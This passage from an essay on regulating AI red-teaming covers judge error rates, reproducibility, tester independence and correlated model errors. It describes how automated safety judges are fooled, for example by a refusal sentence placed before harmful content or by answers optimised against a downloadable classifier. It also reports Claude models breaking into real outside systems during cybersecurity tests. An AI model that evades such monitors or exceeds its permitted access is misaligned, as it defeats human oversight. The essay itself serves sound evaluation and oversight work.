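Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, put the sensitivity of the simple pattern-matching judges supplied with most red-teaming tools at about 0.9 and their false-positive rate at about 0.3. In their own tests, most of the reported jailbreaks turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful request. Suppose testers use such a judge on 10,000 attacks, of which 1 per cent succeed:

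- Of the 100 successful attacks, the judge flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 unsuccessful attacks, it flags 2,970.
- Only 90 of the 3,060 flagged attacks are real, for a precision of about 3 per cent.

The report would give an attack success rate of 30.6 per cent when the true rate was 1 per cent. Even if 5 per cent of attacks succeeded, only about 14 per cent of those scored as successful would be real successes.

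Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct the reported figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In this example, (0.306 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) gives the right answer, 1 per cent. But if the testers had estimated the false-positive rate at 0.29 instead of 0.3, they would have got 2.6 per cent. Because small errors in the estimated rates can distort the result this much when successes are rare, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the test.

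When a test finds no successful attacks, the main concern is that the judge missed some. If the judge catches 80 per cent of successful attacks, the rule of three's bound of 0.06 per cent applies only to those it would catch. The bound on all successful attacks is 0.06 / 0.8 = 0.075 per cent. It rises to 0.12 per cent if the judge catches 50 per cent of them, and to 0.6 per cent if it catches 10 per cent.

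An imperfect judge is therefore a fairly small problem if its sensitivity is high and well measured. If the 80 per cent came from a check where the judge caught 40 of 50 harmful answers, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 66 per cent, which would raise the bound to 0.09 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the judge's misses are spread evenly, which would be wrong if the judge missed most harmful answers in one language.

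The judge's misses do more damage in an adaptive campaign, because the scores determine which prompts the generator develops further. The generator may drop a prompt that worked because the judge wrongly scored the answer as a refusal.

The provider's judge flagged none of the 5,000 answers, so it must very rarely raise false alarms on answers like these. With a false-positive rate of 0.3, it would have flagged about 1,500 harmless answers. A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which an answer counts as harmful, but this also makes the judge miss more harmful answers. A regulator should therefore ask for the judge's sensitivity at the exact threshold used in the test.

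Noumi and colleagues suggest having a second judge check everything the first one flags, and counting an attack as successful only if both agree. If the second judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, precision rises from 14 to 57 per cent when 5 per cent of attacks succeed. This saves a developer a lot of reviewing, but it makes a clean result weaker evidence, because combined sensitivity falls to 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent. A regulator should prefer the opposite rule, under which a person reviews any answer that either judge flags. Combined sensitivity would then be 98.5 per cent, but there would be many more false alarms to review.

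Both calculations assume that the judges make independent mistakes. Noumi and colleagues warn that two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency".

They consider missing scores a more serious defect than noisy ones. An answer can go without a valid score because a call fails, a filter blocks the text or the judge cannot read the format. Red-teaming software often records these cases as failed attacks. Since a filter is most likely to block an answer when the attack is working, this makes the model look safer than it is. If 500 of the provider's 5,000 answers had no valid score, it should report 4,500 clean answers and 500 unknown ones.

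### Comparing two attack success rates

A provider seeking the exemption from independent evaluation in the EU's Code of Practice might point out that its model has a lower attack success rate than one already evaluated. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a lower rate often proves very little. They say the comparison is meaningful only if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each measures its quantity accurately.

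They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be misleading, and red teamers make the same mistake when they compare the best of 392 answers with a single answer. To avoid it, testers have to define what they are estimating by specifying a precise rule for what counts as success, a population of forbidden goals, the attacker's resources and knowledge, and a rule for combining many attempts at one goal into a single result.

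Even with identical definitions, the choice of prompts can distort the measurement, because a high success rate on prompts that aren't clearly harmful mostly shows that the model is helpful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the 160 published prompts they had used in their repetition experiment. The study that introduced those prompts had reported that models answered between 31 and 52 per cent of them without any jailbreak, and over 80 per cent in some categories. One supposedly harmful request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might do so in seven, and clearly would not in two.

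The judge can also distort a comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both models. In their worked example, two models are equally unsafe and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The error rates below follow from their other figures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Judge's sensitivity | 76 per cent | 90 per cent |
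| Judge's false-positive rate | 16 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Reported attack success rate | 46 per cent | 60 per cent |

Model A looks much safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. A provider could honestly report that its judge is 80 per cent accurate on both models and still mislead the regulator.

The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT model used as the judge gave 64 and 36 per cent. Both judges also often misclassified an unusual but safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and attack method,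 and correcting the attack success rates where that performance differs.

### How current judges perform

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless answers, but attacks can produce strange ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four published judges on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, and compared their verdicts with 6,642 human labels. The judges did only slightly better than chance on average on samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Even when several judges agreed almost unanimously, they were sometimes wrong.

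The headline result is too pessimistic for red teaming as a whole because, to save effort, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that make up most red-team output and are easy to score. The study therefore provides little evidence about misses, which matter most for a clean result, and better evidence about false alarms. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for precision. It makes thousands of attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

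Tone can also affect the verdict. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that a refusal sentence placed before harmful content could mislead general language models used as judges, and it twice fooled a careful human reader. The general models often missed harmful answers, while a classifier built for the task tended to flag too many. The paper favours dedicated classifiers but warns that an attacker who can download one can optimise answers against it.

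*Style Over Substance* (2026) tests automated judges by adding fixed phrases that change how an answer sounds but not what it contains. It counts an effect only if it exceeds the judge's "noise floor", which is how often the verdict changes when the judge sees the same input twice. Most of the judges it tested were robust to most of the phrases. Sensitivity to style is therefore a fault to test for in each judge, but it doesn't justify rejecting automated judges altogether.

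*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides software for such tests. On a set of harmful requests, judges gave the expected verdict in an average of 72 per cent of cases after paraphrasing, but in only 50 to 62 per cent after changes to spacing and indentation. On another safety benchmark, paraphrasing reduced the share of expected verdicts more than layout changes did. The team also planted violations in 16 records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of them, and the three other judges missed two each. The samples, of 10 to 16 items per benchmark, are too small to rank the judges, but the results suggest that a judge validated on chat answers needs a separate check before it scores agents.

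Newer models still make many mistakes. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), GPT-6 Astra caught 79 of 100 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 15 of 100 harmless ones. GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, caught 89 and wrongly flagged 12. The models were judging requests, not answers, so these numbers should not go straight into the provider's calculation, but they make 80 per cent a reasonable working assumption until the provider has measured its own judge.

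A judge may also apply the wrong definition of harm. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they largely kept applying their default definition of "unsafe" even when instructed to use a different one. This is a problem for regulation because the law or the regulator is supposed to define which outputs are forbidden. Performance also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

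### A qualification file for a judge

Under DO-330, the user of a tool writes down what it must do, installs it where it will be used, and tests it there. A vendor can supply much of the evidence, but FAS says users must still establish that it fits their own environment. A provider that buys a judge should likewise not rely on the accuracy figure in the sales brochure. Its qualification file might contain:

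- **The task.** A definition of success for each type of harm, with examples of borderline answers and the decision for each.
- **The exact configuration.** The judge's version, instructions, settings and threshold, and the rule for answers it cannot score.
- **A human-labelled sample.** Answers from the target model under the attacks used in the test, including answers the judge did not flag.
- **Error rates.** Sensitivity and false-positive rate with confidence intervals, broken down by harm, language and type of attack.
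- **Stress tests.** Results after changes in tone, layout and length, on repeated identical inputs, and on answers that contain instructions addressed to the judge.

The labelled sample is the hardest part to obtain, because a model that refuses everything produces no harmful answers to test the judge on. The provider can get them from a copy of the model trained not to refuse, then mix them unmarked into the answers the judge scores. If the judge catches 160 of 200 such harmful answers, its sensitivity is probably between 74 and 85 per cent.

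The provider should also report how many answers were harmful, not just how many the judge missed. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, people checked 500 verdicts and found 43 false alarms and three misses. If only 15 of the 500 answers had been harmful, three misses would mean a sensitivity of 80 per cent.

Human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the judge's apparent error rates then measure its agreement with the labellers and not with the truth. At least two people should label each answer separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, and the file should state how often they disagreed. Using another model to label the sample would not solve the problem, because that model's labels would need checking too. FAS notes that for the four strictest levels, DO-330 requires even the tools that check another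 tool to be qualified if nobody verifies their output. It has no such rule at TQL-5, but an AI regulator would have good reason to add one, because the labelled sample is the main evidence that the judge works.

A tool's qualification has to lapse when the conditions it was qualified under change. TÜV SÜD's slides limit a tool's certificate to the certified versions and require separate analysis of any use that the manual does not list. For a verification tool, the FAA expects an analysis of any change to the tool or its operating environment, followed by new verification or requalification. A judge's environment includes the model it scores, because the judge's error rates can differ from one model to another. The provider can test a new version of the judge on the existing labelled answers in an afternoon. But a new target model or kind of attack produces answers that nobody has labelled,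 so the provider has to pay people to label a fresh sample.

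## Whether the results can be reproduced

The provider ran its 5,000 prompts once. If a regulator's laboratory sent the same prompts next month, many answers would have different wording, a few might be harmful, and the product might have changed. How much this matters depends on what the regulator wants to reproduce.

### Four meanings of the word

People call a test result reproducible in at least four senses:

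- Exact repetition: the same prompt gives the same answer.
- A stable rate: the same campaign, run again, gives about the same attack success rate.
- Agreement between teams: another team, using its own attacks, reaches the same conclusion.
- Complete records: an auditor can work out from the files exactly what the testers did.

Aviation certification requires exact repetition and complete records. Under DO-178C, engineers write down each test procedure with its inputs and expected results, so anyone who follows it should see the same outcome. They also keep the software, tests and tools under configuration control, so every item has a version and every change is recorded. They must archive enough to rebuild the same program years later. Stable failure rates across repeated runs hardly come up, because a flight program that passes a test once and fails it later on the same inputs has a fault.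 DO-178C does not require a second team to devise its own tests.

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires "consistent" results. These need not be identical, so the requirement is for a stable rate. One of the Code's optional examples of evidence is the use of public interfaces, technical standards and tools, which makes it possible to repeat a test but does not show that someone repeating it would get the same result.

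### Why identical prompts get different answers

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. Testers can make the software repeat the same random choices by fixing the seed, the number that starts its random-number generator. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely next word, so the answer should never vary.

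In practice the answer does vary, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens if it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition inside a model can depend on how many requests the server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can determine which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

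Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect by asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 word pieces, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

Hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a mathematics competition, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. More precise arithmetic reduced this to zero. The effect was much smaller on a larger set of problems and for models that do not reason at length. Two laboratories with different chips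 could still get different results for the same reasoning model because of rounding alone.

A model may also refuse a request in one run and help with it in another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5 to 12 per cent, although some of those changes came from the judge.

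These figures overstate how erratic the models were on dangerous requests. In a closer study of one model, Larsen found that 89 per cent of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Models' answers seem to vary most where the rule is unclear. In Larsen's study, a single answer from the model matched the majority verdict 99 per cent of the time at temperature zero and 90 per cent of the time at temperature one.

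### What exact repetition costs and what it is good for

Engineers can make a model repeat its answers exactly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed makes random sampling repeatable, but removing the numerical effects requires software whose results do not depend on the other requests in the batch. With such software, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an approach with less overhead that enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, so a provider could use it for tests but not for ordinary traffic.

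Outside testers usually depend on the settings the provider offers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any request that sets a temperature other than the default. If a regulation required testing at temperature zero, outside testers could not comply for some models. The requirement would also be a poor idea if customers use the model at a higher temperature, because the test would cover only one of the many answers they might receive.

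Exact repetition is more useful for checking the records. Suppose the provider runs its whole campaign in a repeatable mode and an auditor picks 100 log entries at random. If replaying them on the same type of hardware gives identical answers, the auditor has strong evidence that the log is genuine and that the provider tested the model it says it tested, though this would not show that the model is safe.

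### Why one campaign is weak evidence

When a language model writes the attacks, the attacker also behaves differently each time. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured this by having four models each make 100 attempts to break into a computer, with the same instructions and controlling software. The computer had three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop open to database attacks, an easily guessed password, and a file server that let anyone in. Each attempt could last up to 25 steps.

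| Attacking model | Runs that broke into nothing | Runs that broke into one or two services | Runs that broke into all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 8 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | 54 | 25 |

The runs that found no way in matter most when judging whether to trust a clean result. A tester who ran the Qwen attacker once would have had a 21 per cent chance of finding no way into a system with three holes. If the runs are independent, the chance of three failures in a row is below 1 per cent, so a few repeat runs make a false clean result much less likely. Single runs are also a poor way to compare attackers. With one run each, Gemini would have failed to come out ahead of Qwen about 36 per cent of the time, counting only complete break-ins.

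The differences between models are less reliable than the variation within each model. Claude ran at temperature 1.0 and the other three at 0.3, because the controlling software did not set a temperature for Claude. All 31 of Claude's empty runs ended early because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The models are also old or small by current standards. But the target was a fixed computer, whereas a red team attacking a chatbot faces random variation in both the attacker and the target.

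Attacks on language models show a similar spread. *AMT-X* (2026) ran one automated campaign three times on identical settings, with 42 attacks per run, and reported full success rates of 67, 69 and 79 per cent. The highest and lowest runs differ by five attacks, which chance can easily explain. Still, a regulator with a limit of 70 per cent would have passed the same models twice and failed them once. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), three repeats of six small experiments gave an average standard deviation of 7 points. The paper argues that its full set of 320 tasks per model keeps the overall rate stable, which is plausible because chance differences tend to cancel out in larger samples.

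The overall success rate can stay steady while the individual findings change. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system. They reproduced 56 in one run and 52 in the next, but they reproduced 11 only in the first run and 7 only in the second. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave agents two attempts at finding flaws in mobile apps under each of 250 configurations. At least one attempt succeeded in 77 configurations, and both succeeded in 47.

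A regulator who tries a reported attack once and fails has not refuted the report. If a jailbreak works once in 100 tries, ten attempts will all fail about 90 per cent of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work again. The EU's ban on systems that produce certain sexual images as a "reproducible outcome" needs a number of this kind. Wei and colleagues already report a reproducibility rate, which measures whether a vulnerability can be triggered again in independent trials.

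Regulators should also decide in advance how closely two runs must agree. If 50 of 1,000 independent attacks succeed, a second run of the same size should usually give a success rate between about 3 and 7 per cent. A result outside that range suggests the difference is not due to chance alone.

A provider whose red teaming finds no failures should state its claim as a failure rate. Suppose the provider finds none in 5,000 prompts, and the regulator then finds one in 5,000 fresh prompts from the same population. The two results do not conflict, because a model that fails on average once in 5,000 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of passing any such run. If all the prompts are independent, combining the runs lowers the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate from 0.06 to about 0.05 per cent. The second run refutes the claim that the model never fails, but slightly strengthens the evidence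 that failures are rare.

### When another team tests the same model

Rerunning the provider's prompts can expose a mistake in the software or a false report, but the second run has the same gaps as the first. If none of the prompts are in Swahili, neither run tests the model in Swahili. Having a new team write its own attacks is a better check, although the team's results may differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

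*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared 45 sets of instructions for an automated red team. Changing the instructions affected both the attacks the software generated and the harms it found. Two honest teams could follow the same test plan and still report different problems because they phrased the instructions differently.

This disagreement helps find faults, so a regulator should want several teams. It also means that the instructions to the attacking model are part of the test method and belong in the report used for certification. If two teams working from different instructions both find nothing, the result is much more convincing than one team finding nothing twice. If only one of them breaks the model, the regulator should believe that team, provided its evidence is sound.

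### What exactly the testers tested

The term "the model" is rarely precise enough to identify a product. In *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, tairc lists other parts the tested system may include, such as system instructions, content filters, user permissions, memory, tools, and the sources it retrieves information from. If the provider will not disclose one of these parts, tairc advises testers to record the gap as a limitation rather than make an assumption.

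In the Code, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. This prevents a provider from testing only one well-protected version. It also means that each result needs to be labelled with the version that produced it.

A hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, would make that label hard to fake, because changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The provider could record hashes of the weights (the model's learned numbers), the system prompt and the filter software, along with the temperature and other settings. An auditor could later check whether the files on the provider's servers match the recorded hashes.

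Matching files are not enough if the surrounding product behaves differently, as it did in a case that Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. Over six weeks in spring 2026, the company made three changes to its coding product while the underlying models stayed the same:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour.
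- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers.

Users noticed the product had become worse, but Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The memory bug got through code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and two unrelated internal experiments helped hide it. The new line in the system prompt had passed weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

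These changes reduced quality, not safety, but a weakened safeguard could go unnoticed in the same way. They did not affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses its models, so a red team that tested through the API could not have detected them, however often it repeated its campaign. Testers should therefore send at least a sample of their prompts through ordinary customer accounts. The provider would have to permit this, but should not know which accounts the testers are using.

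### Which changes should trigger a new test

When aviation engineers change certified software, they do a change impact analysis. They trace the change to the requirements, code and tests it affects, then repeat those tests and any others that could be affected indirectly. A small change can therefore need little new testing.

AI providers cannot narrow the work in this way, because nobody can trace a model's weights to particular behaviours. Even a readable change can have unexpected effects. A line about answer length in the system prompt of Anthropic's product made it worse at programming, so the company now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to that prompt. This approach suits AI regulation better than trying to predict which tests matter.

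The Code requires a provider to update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety justification has been "materially undermined". Further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, serious incidents and better evaluation methods can all be grounds for this. The provider must finish the update and a full risk assessment before it releases a deliberate change to the model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

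The list of grounds is good, but the provider judges what counts as material. A company that considers an update harmless can release it without a new assessment, and nobody outside may know that anything has changed. A stricter rule would tie the testing to the type of change, whatever the provider thinks of its importance. For example:

| Change | Minimum new testing |
|---|---|
| New or further-trained weights | The full campaign |
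| A new tool or memory feature, or a weaker or replaced filter | The full campaign for harms the change could affect, and a broad sample for the others |
| A new system prompt or new default settings | A broad sample and a short adaptive campaign |
| New server hardware or software | A broad sample |
| A newly published type of attack | That attack against the unchanged product |

If a sample gives a rate outside the agreed range, the provider would have to run the full campaign. The provider would also record every change, including those that reach only some users, in a log open to the regulator. Providers often introduce updates gradually, so two customers may be using different versions on the same day.

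The rule would be expensive for companies that change their system prompts every week. Automation makes it more practical than it would be in aviation, because software can run a few thousand prompts overnight. People would still need to score unusual answers.

### Records that outsiders may not see

A complete record contains every prompt and answer, the versions and settings of all the software, the scoring rules, and the number of attempts. Anyone who saw only the summary in an earlier draft of Erdem's study would have drawn a false conclusion about Claude's safety. The draft reported that Claude had refused to continue in 42 per cent of its runs, but the complete logs later showed that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from overloaded servers.

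Repeating the experiment would have been a less reliable way to find the mistake. Erdem collected the runs in late March 2026, and Anthropic scheduled that version of Claude for retirement on 15 June. The Code requires providers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after they release a model, but its list of required records omits the model itself and the complete logs. A regulator that wants to be able to repeat a test should require the provider to keep both, much as aircraft manufacturers keep what they need to rebuild their software.

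Full records are also dangerous to publish. People could use a log of successful jailbreaks to misuse models, and developers could train on it, which would spoil the test. But if the prompts stay secret, outsiders cannot find their faults. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that a set of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for dating tips, which they could do only because another team had published the set.

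The Code resolves part of this conflict by giving the AI Office the provider's full report, while the public version may leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal trade secrets. tairc likewise suggests putting sensitive prompts in restricted annexes, with hashes or cleaned-up examples in the public record.

**Held-out test sets** contain attacks that an outside body keeps secret. Some test designers also put a canary string in their files, a unique piece of text that lets developers recognise the material and leave it out of training. The attacks may not stay secret, because the provider's servers receive every prompt during the test. The Code forbids signatories to store or analyse an outside evaluator's prompts and answers without permission, but normal commercial terms may conflict with this. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 unless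 it expressly authorises an exception. Evaluators should obtain any exception they need before they send prompts, and a second expert should check the hidden prompts for mistakes.

Under an escrow arrangement, the provider deposits the complete prompts, answers, code and settings with the regulator, which opens them for an audit or after an incident. If the provider also publishes a hash of the test plan before the campaign, it cannot change the plan afterwards without detection. Escrow seems best for prompts about weapons, but the regulator has to protect a collection of working attacks and needs enough staff and computing power to use it. For less dangerous subjects, the regulator could publish old prompts once new ones have replaced them, so that researchers can check their quality.

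**Signed logs.** The testing software adds to each log entry a hash of the previous one, and an outside service regularly signs and dates the latest hash. If anyone later deletes or alters an entry, the hashes no longer match. The signature proves only that the log has not changed since it was signed. If the software had recorded a server error as a refusal and discarded the original message, the signed log would preserve the mistake. A provider could also run ten campaigns and submit only the log of the one with the best results. Preventing this would require providers to register every campaign with the regulator before starting it and to account for any that produced no report.

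## Independence of the testers and of the tools

A provider that registers every red-teaming campaign and signs every log may still assign the testing to people who would prefer to find no failures. The team that reports 5,000 prompts without a failure may also have written the prompt templates, built the judge that scored the responses, and committed to the launch date.

Independence can mean three things here. Separation of duties means that people do not check their own work. Institutional independence means that the checker's job, income and access do not depend on the result. Independence of errors means that two checks do not tend to miss the same faults. Two honest people with no connection to each other can still tend to miss the same faults, and so can two language models.

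### Someone other than the developer

DO-178C mainly requires separation of duties. The checker can have the same manager as the developer, and a tool may take the checker's place. The guideline is stricter about quality assurance staff, who check that the project followed its plans. They must also have the authority to get problems corrected.

Even this modest rule prevents a common mistake. A programmer who has misread a requirement will probably write a test that repeats the misreading, so the wrong code passes. Similarly, an engineer who thinks of jailbreaks as role-playing games in English will tend to write templates of that kind, then build a judge that recognises only the failures those templates produce.

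ISO 26262 grades independence in four steps:

| Degree | Who does the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is optional, but a different person should do it |
| I1 | A different person must do it |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The overall safety assessment needs I3 for the most critical functions (level D), I2 at level C, and only I0 at level B. But the review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every level, because if a team rates a steering fault too low, all its later testing will be too weak, however carefully someone checks it.

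Under the EU's Code of Practice, the provider writes the risk scenarios that determine how strong the simulated attacker must be, so an independent person should review those scenarios before anyone writes a prompt. A large developer could reach I3 internally by giving its red team a separate budget and a manager with no stake in the launch, although everyone involved would still work for the company that profits from the launch.

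### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

In aviation, US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to employees of the companies it regulates. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has examined designs on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays them and makes decisions about their careers.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing's unit, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. That year, Boeing changed the flight-control function that later figured in both crashes so that it could move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the function to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying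 it were adequate.

A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the function in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

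One inquiry, by a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary, found the delegation system sound and advised the FAA to keep it. The FAA could hardly have done all the work alone, and the same system had certified many safe aircraft. Congress also kept delegation, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, and it set penalties for managers who interfere with them.

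In-house red teamers are in a weaker position than Boeing's authorised employees were. They produce most of the evidence the AI Office will see, but no public authority appoints them, and they have no formal duty to report to one. Like the FAA, an evaluation unit of 36 people knows too little to tell which files need a closer look.

### Programs that fail together

Suppose the provider avoids all these conflicts of interest by hiring two unconnected teams. How much stronger two clean results are than one then depends on whether the teams make independent mistakes. Software engineers tested this assumption of independence in the 1980s.

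They were testing N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together only once in a million cases.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases.

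Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in slightly under 1 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two cases. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson reported implies that if the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together in only about 126 cases.

The students had not copied from one another. Some made the same logical error, while others made different errors that affected the same awkward inputs, such as three points on a straight line. Voting among several versions still helped, but less than it would have if the errors had been independent. Professional programmers might have made fewer mistakes, but nothing suggests that their mistakes would have been unrelated.

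Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in 1985 why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. Then:

P(two versions both fail) = p<sup>2</sup> + variance of θ

The two failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which makes the variance zero. Otherwise the probability that both occur is greater than p<sup>2</sup>, even when the teams never communicate.

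The same formula applies to judges. Suppose two judges each miss 20 per cent of harmful answers. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4 per cent. But suppose a fifth of harmful answers are hard to recognise, perhaps because they are in Swahili or begin with a refusal, and each judge misses 80 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest. Each still misses 20 per cent overall. Together they miss:

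0.2 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.8 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 13 per cent

The second judge has reduced the misses by about a third, when the provider might have expected it to remove four-fifths of them.

### Attackers and judges with a shared origin

Language models share more causes of error than Knight and Leveson's students did. They learn from much of the same internet text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes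 when they came from different developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025. Models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Neither team measured misses on jailbroken answers, so their figures should not go into the provider's calculation. The figures are still a good reason not to assume independence by default. A provider that buys the best judge and the best attacker from different companies may get less variety than it expects.

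Automated red teaming can miss failures when the attacker or judge model comes from the same developer as the target. The attacker and target may have been trained on the same known jailbreaks, so the attacker writes prompts that the target has already been trained to refuse. The training that led the target to treat an answer as harmless may also lead the judge to rate it harmless. Using one model as attacker, target and judge is the cheapest setup, but it gives the least protection against these problems.

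*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 of the company's own test transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which included the fourth case. Staff noticed the set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

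Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to the second, in which Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known cases again and nothing else as serious.

Only four known cases served as positive controls. A search that catches 47 per cent of such cases would find all four about 5 per cent of the time. The reviewer was a Claude model reading transcripts of Claude models, so it might have made the same errors as they did in classing actions as harmless. A second review of a random sample by people, or by another company's model, would show how likely that is.

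Providers can measure shared misses directly by giving a second judge the human-labelled harmful answers they already need to qualify the first. If each judge misses 40 of 200 answers and their misses are independent, they should share about eight misses. If they share 26 instead, as expected from the earlier example, the second judge adds much less than an independent judge with the same accuracy would.

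Attackers need the same check, with planted faults instead of labelled answers. If each campaign finds 90 per cent of the faults, two independent campaigns would together miss only 1 per cent. But if the attacker always misses the same tenth, perhaps because it never writes long conversations, more campaigns will miss those faults too. The bound of 14 per cent after 20 clean campaigns therefore applies only to attackers of the same kind. To learn about other attacks, the provider needs a different method, such as human experts or an attacker that another team trained on different material.

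### What outside testers can see

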